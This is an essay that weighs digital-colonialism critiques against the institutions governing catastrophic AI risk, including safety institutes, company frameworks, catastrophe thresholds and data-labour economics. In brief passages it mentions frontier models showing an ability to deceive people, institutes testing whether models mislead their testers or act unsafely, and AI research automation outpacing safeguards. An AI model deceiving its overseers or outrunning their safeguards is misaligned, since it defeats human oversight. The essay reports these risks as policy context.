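# Digital colonialism critiques and the governance of catastrophic AI risk

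## What is digital colonialism, and which institutions deal with catastrophic AI risk?

Digital colonialism is the charge that foreign control of digital technology reproduces the domination and dependence of colonial rule. Scholars have mostly directed this charge at social media, surveillance, credit scoring and low-paid data labelling. Some now extend it to the institutions that governments and companies have created, largely since 2023, to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models from causing very large-scale harm.

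The United States and Kenya belong to the same international network for testing AI, but they are in very different positions when a new model appears. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can examine models before their public release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them. In a later order, the Trump administration asked companies to give the government previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

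Kenya has no comparable arrangement. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) describes two good first steps, Kenya's participation in the network and its Communications Authority's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications. But Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate the frontier systems it imports. Until it has this, Kenyan officials will mostly find out how a model behaves in Kenya once Kenyans are using it, and must otherwise rely on evidence from abroad.

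Rich countries can also depend on foreign technology. In September 2026 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute had typically tested models before release. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Another government's decisions had thus put Britain's early access in doubt and restored it in under three weeks. Few people would call Britain a digital colony because of this, which suggests that "colonial" has to mean more than "dependent on foreign technology".

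### The vocabulary

Colonialism, in the ordinary sense, is one country's rule over another people and their territory, usually by force and largely for the ruler's benefit. Coloniality means the patterns of power and knowledge that outlast such rule. An independent state may still export raw materials along railways that a colonial government laid from the mines to the coast, and its courts and universities may work in that government's language. Decolonial scholars try to identify these patterns and undo them. Coloniality is usually the more useful idea for AI, since no AI company governs a territory.

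Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a loop of technological dependence that results in what they call a contemporary form of "technological colonialism". Computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in a few countries, chiefly the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and China. Other countries adopt systems that were designed for use elsewhere and fit them badly. Foreign firms still take the market, often at the expense of local firms, and gain wealth and expertise that give their home countries more influence over standards.

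In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) place today's technology companies in a long history of outside powers undermining African sovereignty, and they see the beginnings of a digital land grab. Their examples include Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and Microsoft's cloud partnership with G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. They accuse the United States and China, neither of which held colonies in Africa, so their claim must be that new powers are taking up the old empires' position in the world economy. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias propose a narrower thesis, data colonialism, which holds that turning human life into data for profit is itself a new stage of colonial appropriation.

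"Global South" is shorthand for most of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific. Some authors prefer "Global Majority", which Okolo and Raji reserve for countries in those regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as minorities. Both labels have unclear boundaries. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, called India the first Global Majority country to launch an AI safety institute, in January 2025, although Singapore already had one and Okolo's own list of regions includes Southeast Asia. The list also includes the Middle East, where the United Arab Emirates has put $500 million into AI. Since most of the critique concerns money and capacity, "poorer countries" is the safer default.

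Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as a highly capable foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose abilities may be enough to threaten public safety. Segun and colleagues refer only to models that break new technological ground. The difference matters a little because Ireri and colleagues' definition counts a model as frontier partly for being dangerous, and much of the AI that poorer countries import poses more ordinary dangers or none.

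### Four claims

The critique contains at least four claims about AI.

1. Poorer countries supply data from which foreign companies build and sell AI, and they get little control or return (the data claim).
2. Workers in poorer countries do much of the low-paid labelling, ranking, filtering and writing that companies need in order to train and check AI models (the labour claim).
3. People in poorer countries absorb a disproportionate share of the harm (the harm claim).
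4. Rich countries and their companies write the rules, and poorer countries have to live with them (the rules claim).

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a country might supply almost no data and still have no say over the rules. The claims can also conflict in practice. Okolo and Raji object that developers train models on data in which the Global Majority is underrepresented, so the models serve it badly. Collecting more data from poorer countries would ease that problem but could worsen the one described by the data claim.

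The claim about rules is the one governments themselves press. At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards. In Orembo's account of the session, most governments from the Global South argued about power and capacity, while scientists warned that frontier models had shown an ability to deceive people.

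### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack, or people losing control of an AI system. Existential risk, the extreme case, threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. Companies and legislators have tried to quantify catastrophic risk, and Ireri and colleagues collect several of these figures and add their own.

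| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | thousands of deaths | hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion in damages |
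| Ireri and colleagues' proposal | thousands dead or gravely injured | 5% of a country's GDP |

In each row, meeting the threshold in either column is enough. The two American statutes set far lower thresholds than the two companies do. Anthropic's definition requires that the model directly cause the devastation and that it would not have happened otherwise, whereas SB 53 requires only that a developer's model "materially contribute" to the harm. Only Ireri and colleagues measure economic loss against the size of the country that suffers it. For an economy of $20 billion, their threshold is $1 billion, a tiny fraction of the loss in either company's definition.

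The companies also list the ways they think such harm could happen. According to Ireri and colleagues, Anthropic prioritizes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and AI that can carry out AI research by itself. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind lists misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. All three lists include automated research because AI that speeds up its own development could outpace the safeguards people have prepared for it.

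### The institutions

"Catastrophic-risk institutions" here means the public bodies, company frameworks, laws and international forums whose main task is to assess or limit catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Their staff check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent or break into computer systems, and whether it misleads the people testing it or takes unsafe actions on its own. As Orembo points out, the institutes' access to these models depends on voluntary arrangements with the developers. Several governments founded institutes after the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Some have since dropped "safety" from their names, including CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

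Their international network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network does not regulate anyone. Its first guidance document advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and eliciting a model's full capabilities.

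In a company safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Several developers promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one. The practice has spread beyond the West at least to the United Arab Emirates, where G42 published its framework in February 2025.

Frontier AI laws turn some of these promises into duties. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and New York's RAISE Act requires a safety protocol. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks.

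After Bletchley and Seoul, the summits continued in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. They produce declarations and voluntary commitments. As the Paris meeting convened, Okolo noted criticism of how the hosts chose participants and of how few poorer countries took part.

The United Nations later created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss it. In a preliminary report to the Geneva meeting, the panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, which it attributed to structural vulnerabilities, limited domestic infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. Both bodies deal with AI in general, so they only partly fit the definition above. The Dialogue matters here because it is open to every UN member state, including poorer ones. The panel's members are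 experts who do not represent their countries.

### Why the critique may not transfer

Most of the critique developed around other institutions. Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. AI ethics deals with bias, privacy, transparency and accountability in systems of every size. The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy belongs mainly to the AI ethics tradition. Okolo and Raji set out its four groups of risk: environmental risks, such as electronic waste and water use; system-level risks, such as bias and breaches of data protection; structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access; and threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of native knowledge. These have almost no overlap with the risks on the companies' lists. The closest match is misinformation, which is related to Google DeepMind's category of "harmful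 manipulation".

Segun and colleagues define AI safety as a field that covers ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms as well as existential ones. A safety institute with a weapons team and a cyber team uses a much narrower definition. The complaint that "AI safety" ignores poorer countries can therefore be true of the institute and false of the wider field, or the reverse, so it helps to ask which one the speaker means.

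Orembo separates model risk, which comes from what a system can do, from deployment risk, which comes from how people use it in a particular society. Credit scoring is a clear example of deployment risk. Suppose a lender in Nairobi buys a scoring system tuned on borrowers with payslips and bank records. Informal workers have neither, so the system rejects them. The problem is that the software doesn't suit the Kenyan labour market, and the lender would learn very little about that from a good test result in London. The colonial critique applies directly here, because it matters a great deal who built the system and whom they had in mind.

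Suppose evaluators in London test whether a model gives an untrained person real help in making a pathogen. The biology is the same in Nairobi, so a model that does help endangers Kenyans too, and they benefit if the developer fixes it, even though they did not run the test. Calling the test Western does not show that its result is wrong.

A capability is only one part of a risk. Ireri and colleagues treat risk as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, the last two of which vary enormously between countries. They argue that evaluators who design tests around well-resourced settings can miss routes to severe harm that run through fragile, interdependent infrastructure. Their conclusion about misalignment is more modest. They expect African conditions to expose failures that any country could suffer, because a model meets situations there unlike those in its training, and they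 think distinctively African kinds of misalignment are less likely. Since they argue for Africa-centred testing, this is a significant concession to the view that some safety findings apply across countries.

The claim about rules needs the least adjustment because it concerns who decides, regardless of what is tested. Even if testers in London accurately measure an AI model's weapons capabilities, people can still ask who chose to test for weapons and who gets to act on a bad result.

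The critics want different things from these institutions. Okolo wrote in a 2025 commentary that safety discussions had focused disproportionately on speculative existential risks and played down present harms, which is an argument for different priorities. Orembo calls the worries about frontier models legitimate and asks for African institutions that can produce their own safety evidence, which is mainly an argument for more capacity. These positions don't divide people into separate camps. A year after that commentary, Okolo co-wrote Ireri and colleagues' paper on severe risks from frontier AI and how to test for them in Africa.

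## What do scholars of data colonialism claim, and how well does the theory hold up?

Okolo and Orembo can make most of their complaints about AI governance without calling anything colonial. The scholars who do rely on the word disagree about what it means. Some use it as a literal description of what technology companies do, some use it as a metaphor, and others use it to mean American control of infrastructure that other countries depend on. The definition affects which institutions the critique applies to. For example, a government body that tests AI models for weapons risks collects very little personal data and runs no phone networks, so it isn't colonial if colonialism means doing those things.

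### The literal thesis

Nick Couldry, a sociologist of media at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a media scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego, developed the most ambitious version of the theory. Their paper *Data colonialism* (2018) begins with the slogan that data is the new oil. Unlike oil in the ground, data about people's lives does not exist until someone builds a system to capture it, so companies have to appropriate it.

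In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Couldry and Mejias use a shopping list to explain what they mean by data. A list on a scrap of paper does not count, but one typed into Google's Keep app does. They are most interested in what happens when algorithms compare the lists of all Keep users.

People put up with this because of what Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, call data relations. These are relations between people and institutions through which companies can extract data and turn it into economic value. Couldry and Mejias expect them to become as natural to people as labour relations, in which workers sell their time to an employer and see that as how one earns a living. For example, someone who wants directions home accepts that an app will record the journey, and after a few years hardly thinks of it as a transaction.

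The industry that does this extends well beyond social media. Couldry and Mejias include makers of phones and internet-connected fridges, platforms such as Facebook and WeChat, data brokers such as Acxiom, and firms such as Uber and Netflix that could not operate without data about their customers. They also include logistics firms, which were connecting flows of data decades before Facebook existed.

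They insist that there is "nothing metaphorical" about the comparison with colonialism. They do not set the argument out in premises, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Data about people's lives is not lying around like a natural resource. Companies have to capture it.
2. Data relations make the capture look like an ordinary part of life.
3. Companies turn what they capture into profit, so human life itself becomes an input to production.
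4. Historical colonialism had the same function. Colonisers took resources on a huge scale, for profit, and made the taking look natural.
5. Whatever has colonialism's function is a form of colonialism.
6. Therefore the capture of data is a form of colonialism.

Few critics deny that companies capture data and profit from it. Most of the problems are in the fifth step, which Couldry and Mejias need to make "colonialism" more than a comparison. Two practices can have a similar effect and still deserve different names, as with a bribe and a campaign donation, which may both buy a politician's attention. The fourth step is also disputable, since conquest and rule over foreign peoples were central to colonialism.

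Couldry and Mejias also make a prediction that nobody can check yet. The profits of historical colonialism helped to create industrial capitalism, and they expect data colonialism to prepare the way for another stage of capitalism, one they consider too new to name.

The legal parallel with historical colonialism is more persuasive. *Making data colonialism liveable* draws on Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who approved of European conquest and was frank about how it had worked. Schmitt thought that colonial powers seized land first and that international law then developed from the seizure. A power that had surveyed a territory scientifically could claim it by "effective occupation", because its knowledge was supposedly superior to the inhabitants'. Couldry and Mejias see technology companies in a similar position. The companies already hold the data and justify this by what big data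 will let humanity know, and lawmakers then argue about how the companies may use it.

Their example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which they say relies on consent and never challenges continuous monitoring itself. Consent is actually only one of several grounds on which the GDPR lets companies process data, but this, if anything, strengthens their point.

However, copying data does not take away what it records, which is an important difference from seizing land. The book opens with the Bororo, an indigenous people of Brazil, who lost their land when settlers took it, whereas a traveller has still made a journey after a company copies the record of it. Google has used this difference to its advantage. In January 2019, a day after it was fined in France for privacy violations, it announced that data was more like sunlight than oil.

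Couldry and Mejias call this an illusion that conveniently avoids the question of protecting people. They argue that people lose the "space of the self", the basic integrity a person needs to be autonomous. This is a serious objection to surveillance, but it replaces the claim that a resource was stolen with the claim that freedom was damaged, and it would apply equally in a country that had never been a colony.

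Couldry and Mejias want the theory of data colonialism to apply to rich countries too. One of their opening examples is the Irish novelist Sally Rooney, who, after a series of fainting spells, turned to an app to remind her to drink water. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they wrote that data colonialism can happen wherever there are people, although they think its consequences are particularly bad where it overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism. The theory therefore gives less support than its name suggests to the claim that poorer countries in particular supply data for little return.

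### Metaphor, and American power

In *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession*, Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi (2016) had already offered "data colonialism" as "one metaphor" for the imbalance between the people who generate data and the firms that own it. They base their explanation on the work of the geographer David Harvey. Marx had treated the violent seizures that started capitalism, such as the eviction of peasants from the land, as a finished stage. Harvey argues that seizure never stopped, because owners of idle capital keep looking for assets they can get for little or nothing.

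Personal data is such an asset. Thatcher and colleagues point out that a single Instagram photograph of a meal is nearly worthless, but becomes valuable when a firm links it to the user's earlier posts, contacts and movements, and then to those of millions of other users. Users give up control of their data when they accept a licence agreement. Investors evidently saw the value, since Google paid $3.2 billion for Nest, a maker of data-collecting thermostats.

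These scholars chose the colonial metaphor to replace the more flattering one of a digital "frontier" that bold companies explore, because a frontier sounds empty while a colony has people in it. Their account explains data capture entirely through capitalism, so it doesn't depend on whether data capture really is colonialism. That makes it easier to defend than the literal thesis, but it gives someone who accepts it no particular reason to discuss the history of any actual colony.

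Michael Kwet's *Digital colonialism* (2019) is much more specific about who dominates whom. Using South Africa as his case, Kwet argues that American multinationals control the architecture of the digital world, meaning its software, hardware and network connectivity, which lets them extract wealth through rent as well as surveillance. In a later essay, also called *Digital colonialism*, he describes American corporations' power over business, labour, social media and entertainment across the Global South.

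If South African firms replaced the American ones and collected the same data, much of the problem Kwet describes would disappear, but the one Couldry and Mejias describe would remain. If the American firms instead stopped collecting data but kept charging South African schools for software they could not do without, Kwet would still object to the rent, but most of Couldry and Mejias's argument would no longer apply.

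Couldry and Mejias complain that Kwet's account could be redescribed as global surveillance capitalism in a neo-colonial setting, and that Kwet says too little about how colonial thinking shapes knowledge. They may be right, but Kwet's account is the easiest to extend to frontier AI, where a handful of mostly American companies own the best models and much of the computing power. However, if such control alone made a country a colony, even Britain would be one, because its early access to those models depends on the US government.

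### From data to AI

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed (DeepMind), Marie-Therese Png (Oxford) and William Isaac (DeepMind), took the critique into AI research. They start from coloniality, which the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano described as a pattern of control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They use "algorithmic coloniality" to mean the operation of this pattern through algorithms, and they sort the resulting harms into three categories.

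Algorithmic oppression means using automated systems in ways that keep one social group below another. Mohamed and colleagues' examples include predictive policing in New Delhi, Kenya's Huduma Namba identity system, and American courts and police forces that rely on data from discriminatory policing.

Algorithmic exploitation means taking unfair advantage of people, often people who are already badly off. Examples include paying "ghost workers" very little to label data and testing unfinished systems where the law is weak. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, worked on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because those countries had weaker data protection than Britain. Mohamed and colleagues say the firm meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. The timing fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted nine months after the American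 election that made the firm notorious. The case still illustrates "ethics dumping", in which organisations take practices that would be unacceptable at home to places with fewer safeguards.

Mohamed and colleagues discuss governance as part of algorithmic dispossession, which occurs when policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented in the debate. They also note that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, at the 2019 G20 summit. They worry that countries joining the debate late will have to adopt rules others wrote for different needs.

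Mohamed and colleagues say little about catastrophic risk. They argue that the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others drew up at a 2017 conference in California, concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They accept that both issues are critical, but object that the principles overlooked the conflict zones in developing countries where people feel security risks first, as well as the question of whose values the principles represented. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the 23 principles also call for AI's benefits and prosperity to be widely shared, although a promise to share benefits doesn't give anyone a say in decisions.

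The framework is too broad because it groups together cases with rather different culprits. The New Delhi police answer to an Indian government, and New Zealand's government was responsible for a predictive child-welfare scheme that initially targeted Māori. The colonial reading fits New Zealand naturally because it is a settler society, but applying it to New Delhi requires an extra argument about where the methods of policing came from. Mohamed and colleagues see the danger and sensibly warn against reducing everything to "West and the rest", but their own model of powerful centres and weak peripheries makes that advice hard to follow.

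Other scholars in Quijano's tradition trace AI's supply chain. Miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo dig up metals for electronics, workers in Kenya or the Philippines label data, and engineers in California earn many times as much as either. Colonial governments used race to decide who did which work, and these scholars argue that the hierarchy survives in an international division of digital labour. They also argue that developers present one region's outlook as everybody's when they train a system mostly on Western text and images and call it general-purpose.

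The theory convincingly describes inequality in who gets paid what, but evidence about data and wages is needed to determine how much AI companies depend on that inequality. Mining is a weaker example. Most cobalt, for instance, goes into batteries for cars, phones and other devices, so AI is at most a small part of the reason it is mined.

In a 2026 workshop paper, Zhang and Lu apply Mohamed and colleagues' categories to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers commonly treat alignment as combining many people's preferences into one objective. Zhang and Lu object that this assumes people's values can be compared on a common scale and are formed on equal terms. That is a fair challenge to a company that decides what a chatbot should say about religion or family life. It is weaker against a test of whether a model deceives its operators, since hardly anyone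 wants a model to do that.

The journalist Karen Hao has brought the critique to a much larger audience. She was recommending *Decolonial AI* to people interested in "AI colonialism" by April 2022, and her book *Empire of AI* (2025) combines a history of OpenAI with reporting on data workers and communities near data centres. Hao compares the leading AI companies to empires. She argues that they take resources that belong to others (including writers' and artists' work), exploit cheap labour, dominate research, and say they have to win or a worse empire will. She calls this a metaphor and acknowledges that the companies do not practise the open violence of the old empires.

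Hao also treats people who fear superhuman AI and people who long for it as two sides of one movement, whose beliefs help justify a few companies' power. This plausibly explains how OpenAI attracted staff and money, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is correct, because a company can profit from a true warning.

These accounts support different parts of the critique:

| Account | What "colonial" refers to | Claims it mainly supports |
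|---|---|---|
| Couldry and Mejias | the capture of human life as data, meant literally | data, but for people everywhere |
| Thatcher and colleagues | a metaphor for firms' power over users | data, again for people everywhere |
| Kwet | American control of digital infrastructure | data, and rules where infrastructure sets the terms |
| Mohamed and colleagues | colonial patterns in algorithms and their governance | labour, harm and rules |
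| Supply-chain accounts | an inherited division of labour and dominance of Western knowledge | data, labour and harm |
| Hao | a metaphor for AI companies' conduct | data and labour, and rules where companies decide alone |

Most of this work predates the first AI safety institute. Mohamed and colleagues come closest to discussing one, because they ask who sets standards and whom those standards protect.

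### Does the theory fit China?

Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, argues that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as a fixed essence that recurs across centuries. Calzati argues that they treat the data industry and the self the same way, and so overlook the particular material and historical conditions in which people came to live with data. Calzati stresses this point especially for China.

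China is a difficult case for the theory because the coloniser and the colonised would belong to the same country. In the nineteenth century, foreign powers forced open Chinese ports and ran parts of Chinese cities. Today, Chinese companies collect data about Chinese people, and the Chinese government makes extensive use of it.

Couldry and Mejias reply that data colonialism differs from its predecessor in having two centres, China and the West, with other players in between. They consider the theory's breadth a strength because it can cover Silicon Valley, the Chinese Communist Party and India's growing data economy. They also argue that a general theory can allow for local differences. Critics need one to oppose advocates of big data, who claim that their methods are valid everywhere, but can still expect the struggle to go differently in each place.

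This is a good answer to the charge that the theory cannot accommodate China, but a weaker defence of the word "colonial". Most people use the word to mean one people's domination of another, such as the settlers' domination of the Bororo. It loses that meaning if American companies colonise Americans and Chinese companies colonise the Chinese.

Kwet avoids this problem by focusing on American companies, but Couldry and Mejias note that he says little about Chinese technology firms in Africa. Although Kwet has argued that American firms have far more power worldwide, this is an empirical claim that could stop being true. If it did, a theory of American empire would have to be about another country, while a theory that defines colonialism by its function could still apply, with different companies as its examples.

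### Colonialism without conquest

Data collection also lacks the violence of colonial rule. According to Couldry and Mejias, the media scholars Segura and Waisbord therefore conclude that "colonialist" is the wrong word for its methods and that "data extractivism" describes the exploitation correctly.

Couldry and Mejias acknowledge the difference, writing in their book that data relations are certainly not a new slavery, since nothing compares with the violence of that institution. They reply that the methods of colonialism always varied. As colonial societies developed, they argue, rulers replaced some of the physical force with law, science and record-keeping, but a few people continued to claim the world's resources, backed by a belief in their own superior reason.

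This reply is weak because the later methods depended on the earlier ones. A colonial land register had authority because soldiers had already taken the land and could return. A licence agreement on a phone has no such history, and the user can usually decline it, though that often means doing without something that everybody else has. Couldry and Mejias are right that people can lose a great deal without physical violence. But Segura and Waisbord's term "extractivism" also describes that loss, without suggesting a conquest that never took place.

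### Extraction and knowledge

Scholars closer to Quijano object that the data colonialism thesis explains extraction well but neglects knowledge. For Quijano, coloniality rests on Europeans' belief that their way of knowing was objective and universal, which allowed them to dismiss everyone else's. If data colonialism is mainly about taking resources, a liberal could accept the entire thesis and propose a stronger privacy law, and a nationalist could accept it and propose that the state keep the data instead, without either of them asking who decides what counts as knowledge.

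Couldry and Mejias do discuss this, so the complaint is more accurate about what they emphasize than about what they cover. They describe big data as a "provincial discourse" whose advocates claim authority everywhere. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, they borrow the phrase "cognitive injustice" from the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos to describe the assumption that the only path to human knowledge is collecting and processing more data. They also reject paying people for their data, because payment would make the collection legitimate.

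An AI safety institute extracts very little from anyone, but it does claim authority to decide which dangers are real and what counts as evidence of them. The part of the theory most relevant to catastrophic-risk institutions is therefore its account of this kind of authority, which its founders developed least.

### Governments that choose foreign technology

A theory about powerful centres can also overlook what everyone else does. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies digital labour, warned in 2017 against treating every unequal international relationship as neocolonial. As Couldry and Mejias summarise the warning, crude talk of data colonialism leaves formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency", as if their people could only be victims. The Osaka Track is a small counterexample, since three large developing countries objected to the text and refused to sign.

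Segura and Waisbord add that Latin America's digital infrastructure was too undeveloped for companies to gather data there as they had in Europe and North America. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism may spread unevenly, but point out that China built an intensely data-driven society in less than half a century and that American companies are now laying much of the missing infrastructure elsewhere. This answers the objection about timing, but not the question of what people do with the technology when it arrives. A market trader might use the sales record from her phone payments to get her first bank loan, while the payment company sells the same record to advertisers. Calling her "colonised" accounts for the sale of her data but not for the loan.

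Bulelani Jili, who researches the spread of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa, gives weight to African governments' own demand as well as Chinese supply. Chinese firms have supplied several of these governments with camera networks and related systems, often with the help of Chinese state finance. Governments want the systems for policing and administration, and some also have an interest in watching their opponents. In Kenya, for instance, Huawei worked with the local telecoms company Safaricom on a police surveillance network for Nairobi and Mombasa.

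These cases complicate the case for digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own data and technology. A government can take control of data from a foreign company and then use it against its own citizens. Couldry and Mejias similarly warn that technological sovereignty practised as nationalism can be as great a threat as data colonialism, and they name Russia and Iran as examples.

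Defenders of the colonial reading can reasonably reply that a willing partner does not prove that a relationship is equal, since colonial powers often ruled through local allies, as the British did through the emirs of northern Nigeria. A government that can get a loan for only one system also has little choice. But unlike the emirs, a modern government can sometimes cancel the arrangement and buy from somebody else. The more alternatives it had, the more responsibility it bears. The same reasoning applies when a poorer country joins an international testing network or adopts a foreign safety standard. Its government's consent counts for something, even if the citizens would have chosen differently.

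### When does the word "colonial" matter?

One way to test what the word "colonialism" adds is to imagine today's inequality of power without the colonial history. If a conclusion still follows, unequal power is enough to support it.

Many of the critics' conclusions hold without any appeal to colonialism. A data worker who accepts bad terms because there is no other job has a complaint against the employer whether or not Kenya was ever a British colony. An informal worker rejected by a badly designed credit system has a complaint too. People who must live with a rule have a claim to some say in it, so British officials could resent a decision made in Washington as reasonably as Kenyan officials could. Even Couldry and Mejias's best argument, that constant monitoring damages a person's autonomy, does not depend on colonialism.

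History does help explain how things got this way. Mohamed and colleagues observe that many ghost workers live in former colonies, and it is hard to explain why so much English-language data work goes to Nairobi or Manila without mentioning that English-speaking colonial powers once ran the schools there. But how an injustice arose is a separate question from why it is unjust.

A demand for reparation, by contrast, does depend on the history, because it requires a past wrong, a present disadvantage that the wrong helped to cause, and someone who inherited responsibility for it. The last requirement is hard to meet for frontier AI. Britain colonized Kenya, for example, but most of the companies are American. A critic could argue that American firms profit from an order that European empires built, but profiting from a wrong is a weaker ground for owing compensation than committing it.

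The other conclusion that needs the history, or at least the idea of coloniality, is about whose knowledge people trust. Suppose researchers in Nairobi and Toronto had the same access to a model, used the same methods and reported equally serious failures, but evaluators abroad acted only on the Toronto report. An inherited ranking of whose knowledge counts might explain that, but a shortage of money or computing power in Nairobi would not. If the evaluators ignored Nairobi only because nobody there had been able to test the model, unequal access would be enough to explain it, and giving the researchers access should fix it.

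## Do AI models and their safeguards depend on data and low-paid work from poorer countries?

The claims about data and labour are easier to test than the theories behind them because they are partly about measurable facts, such as who does the work, what it pays, and how much training material comes from which countries. AI companies have clearly relied on low-paid workers in poorer countries to make their models polite and useful, and for some tasks they still do. They seem to rely on these workers much less for the safeguards that matter most to catastrophic-risk institutions, which are those against weapons and cyberattacks. The data claim is weaker because so little of the training material for frontier models appears to come from poorer countries, although free chatbots may be changing that.

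### Where people enter

A developer first trains a model to predict text, most of it from the web. This model writes fluently, but it may answer a question with more questions, and it reproduces the abuse in its training text. To correct this, workers write good answers to sample prompts for the model to imitate. They also rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their rankings.

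The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The predicted probability that a worker prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A is one point ahead, it is about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

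OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explained in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In a small voluntary survey of the contractors, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, so the contractors, many of them from poorer countries, made more difference to how useful a model seemed than a hundredfold increase in size.

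Workers also label harmful text so that developers can build filters, as in the Kenyan case below. Others probe models for failures, a practice known as red-teaming. The claim about reliance on low-paid work from poorer countries fits red-teaming poorly, and the usual complaint is instead that people in those countries do too little of it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic collected nearly 39,000 attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour, all from crowdworkers in the United States. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 and acknowledged that the group leaned towards academics with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

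### The Kenyan safety filter

The best-known evidence for the labour claim is Perrigo's TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. About three dozen workers labelled the passages, and OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it built into ChatGPT to catch toxic output before users saw it. Such a detector can also remove toxic passages from the training data of later models.

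OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Perrigo reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. Sama gave a different range for their pay. The worker's share of the contract price is as follows.

| Worker and source of the figure | Take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labeller, according to Perrigo | $1.32 to $1.44 | 10.6% to 11.5% |
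| Senior labeller, according to Perrigo | up to $2.00 | up to 16% |
| All workers, according to Sama | $1.46 to $3.74 | 11.7% to 29.9% |

Sama would not name the jobs that paid near the top of its range. It said that the price also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders' salaries. Even so, the workers' pay was a small part of the bill. Doubling the lowest wage would have added $1.32 an hour, or less than 11%, to what OpenAI paid (ignoring taxes). OpenAI put the value of the contracts at about $150,000. If Sama billed all of that at the hourly rate, OpenAI bought about 12,000 hours of work, and the workers took home between $16,000 and $24,000 in total by Perrigo's figures. By the time the story appeared, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

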